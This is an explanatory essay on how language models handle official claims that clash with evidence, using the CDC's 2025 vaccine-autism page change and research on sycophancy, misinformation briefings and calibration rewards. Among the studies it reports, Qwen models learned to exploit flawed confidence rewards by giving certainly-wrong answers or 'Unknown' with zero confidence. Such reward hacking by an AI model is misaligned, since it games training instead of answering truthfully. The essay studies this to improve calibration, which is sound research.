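On November 19, 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its web page on vaccines and autism. The CDC had long said that studies show no link between the two. It now said that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim", because studies have not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed with an asterisk. According to a footnote, the CDC kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee.

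The research points the other way. In a Danish study published in 2019, Anders Hviid and colleagues followed 657,461 children, of whom 6,517 were diagnosed with autism. Children who had received the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) were diagnosed at 0.93 times the rate of those who had not, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. So the data are compatible with no effect, with a somewhat lower risk, or with a risk up to 2% higher. About 1% of the children had autism, so 2% more would be

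$$0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.0002,$$

or two extra cases in every 10,000 children.

Such a study can't rule out an even smaller effect, but no study of any size could. The CDC's new standard would therefore also rule out saying that bread, or anything else, doesn't cause autism.

The CDC had a better point about vaccines other than MMR. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, found too little good evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A calibrated model should therefore be surer that MMR doesn't cause autism than it is about each of the other vaccines. But limited evidence about a vaccine isn't evidence that it causes harm. In 2025 Hviid and other Danish researchers studied 1.2 million children and found no higher risk of autism in those who had received more aluminium, an ingredient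 in several infant vaccines.

The CDC's change of position on vaccines and autism is very weak evidence, so it should have had little effect on a model's answer. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, told *The New York Times* that he had personally instructed the CDC to make the change. *The Washington Post* reported that the CDC scientists responsible for the subject had not been consulted. A secretary with these views might well have ordered the change whether or not vaccines caused autism.

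Suppose a model was 99.9% sure that there is no link, and the change was 1.5 times as likely if there is a link as if there isn't. Both numbers are invented. The odds against a link fall from 999 to 1 to

$$\frac{999}{1} \times \frac{1}{1.5} = \frac{666}{1},$$

which is still a probability of 99.85%. If the CDC's scientists had instead changed their minds after a large new study, the ratio would have been much higher and the model should have moved a long way.

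The American Academy of Pediatrics rejected the CDC's new text, and in December 2025 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced that its vaccine safety committee had reviewed the evidence again and found no causal link. A model told to defer to health authorities would therefore have had to choose between them. A model told to distrust authority wouldn't have had a single answer either, because the CDC and its critics were all mainstream authorities.

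Good tests of how chatbots handled the change are hard to find. Such a test would need at least two questions, one on whether vaccines cause autism and one on what the CDC says about it. After November 19, the right answers no longer matched. A model trained on older text and unable to search the web might answer the first question correctly but get the CDC's position wrong. A model that searched the web and relied on government sites might report the CDC's position correctly but give the wrong answer about vaccines.

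Askell and Carlsmith say that if someone asks Claude what a tarot card means, Claude can explain without discussing whether tarot works, because the user can see that the answer is only about the practice of tarot. But they ask for more care where an answer could do harm, as with alternative medicine. By the same reasoning, Claude should report the CDC's position accurately to anyone who asks, and add that the research doesn't support it.

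OpenAI's 2025 rules lead to much the same answer, as long as the model doesn't assume a source is reliable because its web address ends in ".gov". The rules also reserve definitive medical advice for licensed professionals. This shouldn't stop a model from answering plainly whether vaccines cause autism, because that is a general question of fact, and a parent can still discuss a particular child with a doctor.

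### The government as a customer

The US government also has some influence over what models say because it buys them. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful, to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

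One of the order's examples of bias was a model that said a user shouldn't misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec includes almost the same question, whether misgendering someone would be acceptable to stop a nuclear war, and gives a plain "yes" as the correct answer.

In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance that requires agencies to put the two principles into their contracts. Agencies must also collect vendor documents, such as acceptable use policies and model descriptions, and get a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. The guidance relies mainly on disclosure, which seems sensible because a list of approved answers would have been harder to reconcile with truth-seeking.

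The buyer may also be a party to the dispute. An official could argue that a model which flatly denies a link between vaccines and autism fails to acknowledge uncertainty, and cite the CDC's page as contradictory information. The vendor could reply that the page is not reliable information and that hedging would violate the requirement to be truthful. Both would be relying on the same sentence in the order. If the vendor breaks these rules and fails to fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model, so the vendor has a reason to give in. The order covers only models the government buys, but a company that sells similar models to everyone else might find it easier to change them all.

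### Follow the expert bodies

A developer could tell its model to follow recognized expert bodies. These bodies employ specialists who may spend months reviewing evidence that a model would skim in seconds. They publish their reasons, which other people can challenge. A user can also check the model's report of their position much more easily than its reading of 50 studies.

This policy also makes a model harder to manipulate. Collins and colleagues got ChatGPT to produce nonsense about physics by giving it fringe papers and telling it to trust them. Checking claims against what physicists' professional bodies accept would make a model harder to fool this way, but only if its instructions allowed it to check.

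The vaccine page shows the risk of relying on one body. The natural fix is to consult several that don't answer to the same government. Here the WHO and the American pediatricians would have outweighed the CDC. But consulting several bodies won't always be enough. In March 2020 the WHO told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne, and many national agencies emphasized droplets and surfaces. That July, 239 scientists signed an appeal to take airborne transmission seriously, and the WHO acknowledged it more clearly in 2021. A model that followed the expert bodies would have been wrong for about a year.

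### Follow the evidence

A model that judged the evidence for itself might have done better on airborne transmission. It could also have kept its answer on vaccines without anyone updating a list of trusted agencies. This approach is closest to what Anthropic asks for.

Another argument for this policy is that no model can avoid judging evidence altogether. Even a model that follows expert bodies has to decide which ones to follow and what to do when they conflict. Models are also getting better at judging evidence, and in mathematics they have already disproved conjectures that most specialists believed.

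A computer can check a mathematical proof but not a public health claim, so when a model disagrees with a health agency, the user can't easily tell whether the model or the agency is wrong. The model's stated confidence may not help much, because post-trained models are often overconfident. A developer could also present its own opinions as the model's reading of the evidence. OpenAI raised a related concern about values in March 2026, writing that if its models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be adjudicating morality "at a very broad level".

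Under the sensible version of this policy, a model counts an official position as evidence and departs from it only for a specific reason. On vaccines, the reasons would be the large studies and the lack of new research behind the CDC's change. "Agencies are often wrong" would not be enough, because it applies equally to every agency statement.

### Report the spread of views

A model could also describe who believes what and leave the conclusion to the user. It then only has to be right about people's positions, which are easier to check than the disputed facts. This respects users' ability to think for themselves and keeps one company from settling public arguments. It is also the most accurate answer to a contested question, such as how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate.

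On settled questions, the policy can mislead people even when every sentence is true. "The CDC says that a link has not been ruled out, while pediatricians say there is none" is accurate, but a parent could easily conclude that researchers are divided. The policy also lets a government make a settled question look open just by ordering a change to a web page. If the model also reported why each body holds its view, the parent would learn that the pediatricians' position rests on studies of hundreds of thousands of children and that the CDC's followed an instruction from the health secretary.

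A model can combine the three policies in one answer. On vaccines and autism, it could say that large studies have found no link, that most medical bodies agree, and that the CDC has said otherwise since November 2025 without new research to support it. On the minimum wage, it could put the range of economists' views first, because there is no settled finding to report.

### One mistake, many people

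Suppose a million parents each ask a different doctor the same question, and each doctor independently has a 5% chance of being wrong. About 50,000 parents will get a wrong answer. If they all ask one model that has the same 5% chance of being wrong and always gives the same answer, the expected number is still 50,000, but there is a 5% chance that all million parents get a wrong answer and a 95% chance that none do.

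The second situation is more dangerous when harm grows faster than the number of people misled. Measles, for example, spreads easily once vaccination falls much below 95%. If a few parents in each town refuse the vaccine, most outbreaks will stay small, but if all parents refuse, measles will return everywhere. Shared mistakes are also harder to notice. Parents have a reason to look further when their doctor and a friend's doctor disagree, but not when everyone hears the same thing.

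Askell and Carlsmith raise a similar worry about Claude's actions, since its errors can repeat across conversations and become harder to correct. They conclude that for now Claude should lean strongly toward conventional behavior. This worry is a good reason for a model not to alert the authorities on a hunch, but it applies less to answering questions, because repeating a false official claim also misleads a great many people.

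The example exaggerates the problem. A model's answers vary with the wording of the question, so its mistakes reach only some users. A developer can also correct a model much faster than anyone could retrain thousands of doctors. According to xAI, the faulty instructions in July 2025 were active for only 16 hours, though a less obvious error than praise for Hitler might have lasted for months.

Following official bodies still leaves a single point of failure, which is the agency instead of the developer. If every chatbot had followed the CDC, one edit to a web page would have changed the answer for all their users overnight. Letting each model judge for itself would spread the risk only if models made different mistakes. On contested economic questions, though, models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same company.

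Askell and Carlsmith compare healthy reliance on AI to relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, where people's trust responds to how reliable the source is. A model can support such trust by naming the studies and official statements behind its answer. Few parents will read a Danish study of 657,461 children, but a pediatrician or a journalist can, and one person who finds a mistake can report it for everyone who received the same answer.

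## How can models learn to reject falsehoods without doubting truths?

A company can ask its model to be as confident as the evidence warrants, but asking doesn't make the model able to do it. Mixing popular truths into a training set of myths should help. Researchers have also tried briefings, step-by-step prompts, longer replies, different rewards and votes among models.

### Teach the tactics, with a reminder

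In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) taught models and people how misinformation persuades. They used GPT-4o to help sort the tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims, in 51 languages, into 13 groups. About 65% of the claims appealed to authority, about 65% to emotion and 30% to fear. Conspiracy theories tended to appear with fabricated information and appeals to fear.

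A briefing on these patterns can help with claims that nobody has checked yet, because it doesn't depend on the facts of any one claim. But people use the same tactics to promote true claims. A warning that smoking causes lung cancer cites authorities and frightens people, so a model that had learned only the tactics might start to doubt it.

The researchers therefore tested the tactics with and without a reminder that a tactic describes "how a claim is communicated, not whether it is true". For models, they added an instruction not to lower a rating just because a claim used a tactic.

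Two models, answering as 50 simulated American adults, rated claims from 1 to 7 for believability. The 40 true claims came from news outlets and official sources, and GPT-4o invented 240 false ones about the same events. The table shows the average ratings from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, counting only the 105 false claims it reported having no factual basis to judge.

| Briefing | True claims | False claims | Gap | Area under the ROC curve |
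|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.26 | 4.38 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Prompt to consider accuracy | 5.11 | 3.95 | 1.16 | 0.70 |
| Tactics only | 4.82 | 4.38 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Reminder only | 5.45 | 4.17 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| Tactics and reminder | 5.40 | 3.44 | 1.96 | 0.81 |

The tactics alone made Gemini doubt true claims more, but not false ones, which halved the gap between its ratings of the two from 0.88 to 0.44. Adding the reminder widened the gap to 1.96, and Gemini then believed true claims slightly more than it had with no briefing. The area under the ROC curve moved the same way, so Gemini was not just using the rating scale differently.

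OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini didn't have this problem. Across all 280 claims, the tactics alone widened its gap from 0.77 to 1.61. The reminder widened it further, to 2.06, but left the area under the curve at about 0.81, so it spread the ratings out without improving their order. A briefing that is safe for one model therefore may not be safe for another.

The test probably overstates how much the briefing helps. The true claims were plain statements, such as that a container ship brought down a bridge in Baltimore in March 2024, while GPT-4o wrote four-fifths of the false claims using a list of persuasion tactics. Such tactics were therefore probably a better sign of falsehood in the test than they are in ordinary life. A harder test would include frightening truths, such as health warnings, and dull falsehoods.

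The results for people were weaker. The researchers randomly gave 749 American adults one of the same five briefings and asked each to rate 20 claims. The gap averaged 2.05 points with no briefing and 2.28 with the tactics and the reminder, a difference of 0.23 that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.58). On topics that people said were unfamiliar, the full briefing widened the gap by 0.42 (interval 0.03 to 0.80), compared with 0.04 on familiar ones. That makes sense, since people who know the facts need clues from the wording less. But people reported their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing might have affected their answers.

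People did not become more cynical. Average belief in true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 in all five groups, even among people who learned the tactics without the reminder. Guo and colleagues also ruled out a fall of more than 0.3 standard deviations in any group. This is stronger evidence than finding no significant fall, because a small study can easily miss a real fall.

### Ask about the opposite

A model may also need help to separate the evidence for a claim from the user's confidence in it. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured how far a user's opinion moves an answer when the user gives no reasons. They asked yes-or-no questions from debate websites and added a remark such as "It is certainly the case" or "It is certainly not the case". Let $y_+$ be the share of "yes" answers after a nudge toward yes, and $y_-$ the share after a nudge toward no. Leaving out a tiny constant that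 prevents division by zero, the score is

$$S = \log_{10}\frac{y_+}{y_-}.$$

A model that answers yes 60% of the time after the first nudge and 30% after the second scores 0.30. A score of zero means the nudges make no difference overall, and a negative score means the model tends to shift away from the answer the user suggests.

The researchers first tried telling models not to be sycophantic or let the user's premise influence the answer. This helped some models but made others worse. With the instruction, Llama 4 Scout agreed with users more, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 became more likely to disagree with them. This may be because the instruction gives the direction of the correction but not its size. A model that can't detect how much the user has influenced its answer has to guess how much to correct.

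Their alternative takes the model through five steps:

1. Note what the user suggests and give a first reaction.
2. Say what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite.
3. Decide which side general knowledge favors.
4. Answer as if the user had expressed no opinion.
5. Give a final answer.

If the answers to the first two steps differ, the user's opinion may be the cause, because nothing else has changed. The prompt includes ten worked examples of this reasoning.

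The five steps brought most scores close to zero. When users sounded certain, Llama 4 Scout scored 0.06, Claude Opus 0.02 and Mistral Large 3 0.01, although Gemma 3 4B still scored 0.37. Claude Haiku overcorrected. When users said something was "probably" or "probably not" the case, the five steps moved its average score from about zero to −0.24. When users were certain, its score was already −0.35 without the steps and became −0.37 with them. It said yes less than half as often to users who were sure of yes as to users who were sure of no.

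The worked examples may have contributed to this, because the first reaction contradicts the user in all ten. In one, the user is certain that humanity's carbon footprint is the main reason for global warming, and the example answer begins with "No" before ending with "Yes". The final answers agree with the user in half of the examples, so they don't teach a model always to disagree, but the first reactions still give it practice at rejecting a claim because the user made it. A researcher could test whether this matters by rewriting some of the first reactions to agree with the user.

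A remedy like this should still let the model respond to real evidence. Bhalla and Gligorić tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 questions. When the user leaned toward yes, the model answered yes about 42% of the time with the five steps alone. Adding supporting evidence to the prompt raised this to between 57% and 59%, and adding opposing evidence lowered it to between 28% and 32%. The model therefore still responded to evidence, but they did not measure how much it would have responded without the five steps. The debate questions also have no answer key, so a score of zero shows only that a model is consistent and doesn't establish that its answers are correct.

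Another weakness of the comparison between the two remedies is that models given the plain instruction had to answer in one word, while those given the five steps could write out their reasoning. Writing out the reasoning might account for part of the improvement.

### Give the model room to reason

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested how extra space to write affects a model's final answer. Four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters first answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning. The user then expressed doubt and asked whether the model was sure, without giving a reason. The model wrote a reply of limited length before giving its final answer.

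| Model and test | Longest reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 tokens | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
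| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |

Longer replies helped the models correct many more of their mistakes, but did not generally stop them from abandoning right answers. On MMLU, Qwen3-4B abandoned right answers more often when allowed longer replies. A test that cuts replies short and counts only abandoned answers will therefore miss most of the benefit.

Sycophancy and warranted updating can share some internal mechanisms in a model, and Lee's results suggest that reasoning helps to separate them. Lee trained a classifier on a model's internal activity to predict which wrong answers the model would correct, then applied it to right answers. With short replies, the classifier also helped predict which right answers the model would abandon, which suggests that a single tendency to change its answers may underlie both. With long replies, the classifier did not improve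 on predictions of abandonment based on the model's initial confidence alone.

Lee also tried to make Qwen3-4B less likely to change its answers by altering its internal activity while it answered without reasoning. This cut the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the share of mistakes it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%.

Whether a challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Let $a$ be its initial accuracy, $k$ the share of right answers it abandons and $c$ the share of wrong answers it corrects (here $c$ is not the threshold). Its accuracy changes by

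$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k,$$

which is positive when

$$a < \frac{c}{c+k}.$$

For Qwen3-4B on MMLU with long replies, the break-even accuracy is 43.2 / (43.2 + 13.6), or 76%. The model started below that, at 66%, so the challenges helped. OLMo-2 7B started at 77% on ARC, above its break-even point of 74%, and lost 1.2 points, though that loss could be due to chance.

This rule follows from the definitions, so it would hold for any model. It shows why changing answers when challenged can help a weak model but harm a strong one. If a model with 90% accuracy changed its answers at Qwen3-4B's rates, each round of challenges would lower its accuracy by about 8 points. A stronger model would probably give in less often, but a developer should measure that rather than assume it.

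The user's doubt may explain little of these gains. The models gave their first answers without reasoning, so they could first reason in the long reply. Lee did not test models that reasoned through a second answer without being challenged. The challenges also contained no arguments, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning helps a model tell good objections from bad ones. Reasoning also doesn't always protect true claims. In Zahraei and colleagues' study of summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported true claims less faithfully when it reasoned first.

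### Reward honest confidence

Developers can reward honest confidence as well as right answers by using a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. Under such a rule, a forecaster does best, on average, by stating the probability they actually believe.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reward called RLCR, which Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT built from the Brier score. The model states a confidence $q$ with each answer. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

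$$R = z - (z-q)^2.$$

Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The average reward is then

$$p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the model's average score otherwise. If $p$ is 70%, stating 70% scores 0.49 on average, stating 100% scores 0.40, and stating 50% scores 0.45. Choosing its best answer also raises the model's average score, because $p^2$ rises with $p$.

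This second incentive depends on the size of the penalty, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, explain. If a developer uses only the Brier penalty, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. If the developer keeps the point for a right answer but doubles the penalty, an honest attempt earns

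$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$$

on average. This is negative when $p$ is below one half, so the model does better by writing "Unknown" with zero confidence, which earns exactly zero.

Models learned to exploit both mistakes. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 3B was right after training with each reward. The questions were about a set of passages, some of which the researchers had removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
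|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers, Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers, doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says RLCR resists this trick because the Brier penalty can't exceed 1. That can't be the whole explanation, because the doubled penalty also has a limit. The penalty must also be small enough, relative to the point for a right answer, that an honest attempt is always worthwhile.

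In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained models on mathematics with RLCR and with their own reward, RL-ARC. RL-ARC also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning. When the answer is right, the reward penalizes any difference between that confidence and the model's confidence in the answer. When the answer is wrong, it penalizes any confidence in the reasoning. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE), in percentage points, on mathematics and on other questions, including factual ones.

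| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, other | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Qwen3-8B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 54 | 49 | 42 | 34 |
| Right answers only | 40 | 50 | 32 | 48 |
| RLCR | 22 | 20 | 16 | 22 |
| RL-ARC | 18 | 16 | 15 | 17 |

Rewarding only right answers made Qwen3-8B's calibration on other subjects much worse, while both rewards for honest confidence improved it. RL-ARC did so with little or no loss of accuracy compared with rewarding only right answers. But better calibration didn't always make a model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. After RL-ARC, the area under the ROC curve for Qwen2.5-7B's confidence on the other subjects was only 0.54, barely above chance.

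Some of RL-ARC's advantage may come from making models more cautious. Suppose its two extra penalties have the same weight, $\lambda$. Choosing both confidences to earn the most on average gives a stated confidence in the answer of

$$q = \frac{p}{1+\lambda p(1-p)},$$

which is always below $p$ when $p$ is between 0 and 1. With a weight of 1, a model that is right 70% of the time would do best by stating about 58%. This helps if a model would otherwise be overconfident, but it could make a well-calibrated model hedge on settled facts.

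A scoring rule also can't fix a one-sided training set. If every popular claim in training were false, a model could get the best possible score by giving every popular claim a probability of zero. A scoring rule can't grade answers to contested questions either.

### Look for the surprisingly popular answer

In 2017, Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a way to find a correct answer that most people reject. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

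Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, explain the method by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is much better known. Suppose 80% of people say yes, and expect 95% to agree with them. The other 20% know about Harrisburg, and also know that most people don't, so they expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction is

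$$0.80 \times 95\% + 0.20 \times 80\% = 92\%.$$

Only 80% actually say yes, which is less than predicted. "No" gets 20% when people expected 8%, so it is the surprisingly popular answer.

The method can also pick the majority's answer, so it isn't contrarian. Suppose 90% of people say that smoking causes lung cancer, and they expect 92% of people to say so. The other 10% disagree and expect only 60% to say so. The average prediction is 88.8%, which is less than the actual 90%, so the method picks "yes".

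The surprisingly popular method needs some people who know the truth and also know that others are mistaken. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked for this pattern in five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. They asked each model the same questions 25 times and combined the answers using several methods, including majority votes, votes weighted by confidence and the surprisingly popular method. No method was consistently better than taking a single answer. On forecasting questions, all of them did about as well as chance.

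The surprisingly popular method did better on BoolQ, a set of factual yes-or-no questions, where it beat the average single answer for four of the five models by 1 to 6 percentage points. But the test used only 100 BoolQ questions, too few to tell gains of that size from luck.

On 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The exam's makers had filtered out questions that leading models could answer. As with TruthfulQA, rejecting the usual answer works well on questions chosen because the usual answer is wrong. On BoolQ, the surprisingly popular answer was right 60% to 82% of the time, so reversing it would usually have given the wrong answer.

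Voting adds little if models make the same mistakes. Researchers found that when several models were wrong about the same problem in a set of mathematics problems, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. The researchers also showed models random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet correlations between pairs of models reached 0.35. The measure discounts agreement that comes only from preferring the same letters overall, so the models must have reacted to the strings in similar ways.

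Models' choices on nonsense questions may not predict their mistakes on medical ones, and 0.35 was the highest correlation, not the average. But if errors on real questions were correlated this strongly between every pair of models, five models would provide about as much information as two independent ones, and no number of models would provide as much as three.

The models were better at predicting what other models would say than at judging what was true. The researchers suggest using those predictions as a warning, for example to make a system look up a source before it answers. Looking up a source adds new evidence, unlike collecting more votes from similar models.

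### A test with matched claims

Each of these studies leaves out something developers need to know. Guo and colleagues used true and false claims but didn't sort them by popularity, and Lee tested only challenges that gave no reasons. A better test would combine four kinds of claims, two kinds of questions and two kinds of corrections, and compare the same model before and after a remedy.

The claims should include both popular and unpopular truths, and both popular and unpopular falsehoods. Researchers should survey how many people believe each claim, so that they can pair a myth that 60% of people believe with an equally popular truth. If all the popular truths were as obvious as the link between smoking and cancer, a model could accept nearly all of them even after becoming much more doubtful. Paired claims should also match in subject, length and wording, and the right answer should be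 "no" as often as "yes". To check the matching, researchers can test whether a classifier that sees only the wording, or a program that always rejects the popular answer, does better than chance. Neither should.

Researchers could use surveys of experts, such as the panel of economists, to test whether a model can tell settled questions from contested ones. They would ask the model for its answer, its confidence and its estimate of how experts are split. The settled questions should include some that the public disagrees about, because otherwise a model could pass by detecting public controversy.

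To test corrections, researchers would first let a model reason before answering. They would then suggest right answers to some of the questions it got wrong, and wrong answers to some it got right. Each suggestion would come from a user who gives no reasons, a user who gives evidence, or a reliable source. Right and wrong suggestions should use the same wording. For another group of questions, the researchers should only ask the model to think again, to separate the effect of the correction from that of extra reasoning.

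No single number can summarize the results, because an improvement in one part can hide damage in another.

| Part of the test | Scores to report | Sign of overcorrection |
|---|---|---|
| True and false claims | Shares accepted ($H$ and $F$), discernment and threshold, separately for popular and unpopular claims | The model accepts fewer popular truths |
| Confidence in those claims | Brier score, ECE and average confidence, separately for true and false claims | Confidence in true claims falls |
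| Settled and contested questions | Share of each that the model calls open, and the error in its estimate of how experts divide | The model calls more settled questions open |
| Good and bad corrections | Share of each that the model accepts, by source, and the change in accuracy | The model accepts fewer good corrections |

If a model's threshold rises by 0.7 for popular claims and by 0.1 for unpopular ones, the difference of 0.6 measures how much more contrarian it has become. Researchers should also report accuracy on several mixes of true and false claims, such as one with 50% true claims and one with 80%.

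The test would have to be fairly large. With 400 popular truths, an acceptance rate near 90% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but with 50 the margin is about 8, which could hide serious harm. Before starting, the researchers should state the largest drop in the acceptance rate for popular truths that they would tolerate, and afterward check whether the results rule out a larger one. They should also keep some subjects out of training, so that a model can't pass by memorizing which myths are false.
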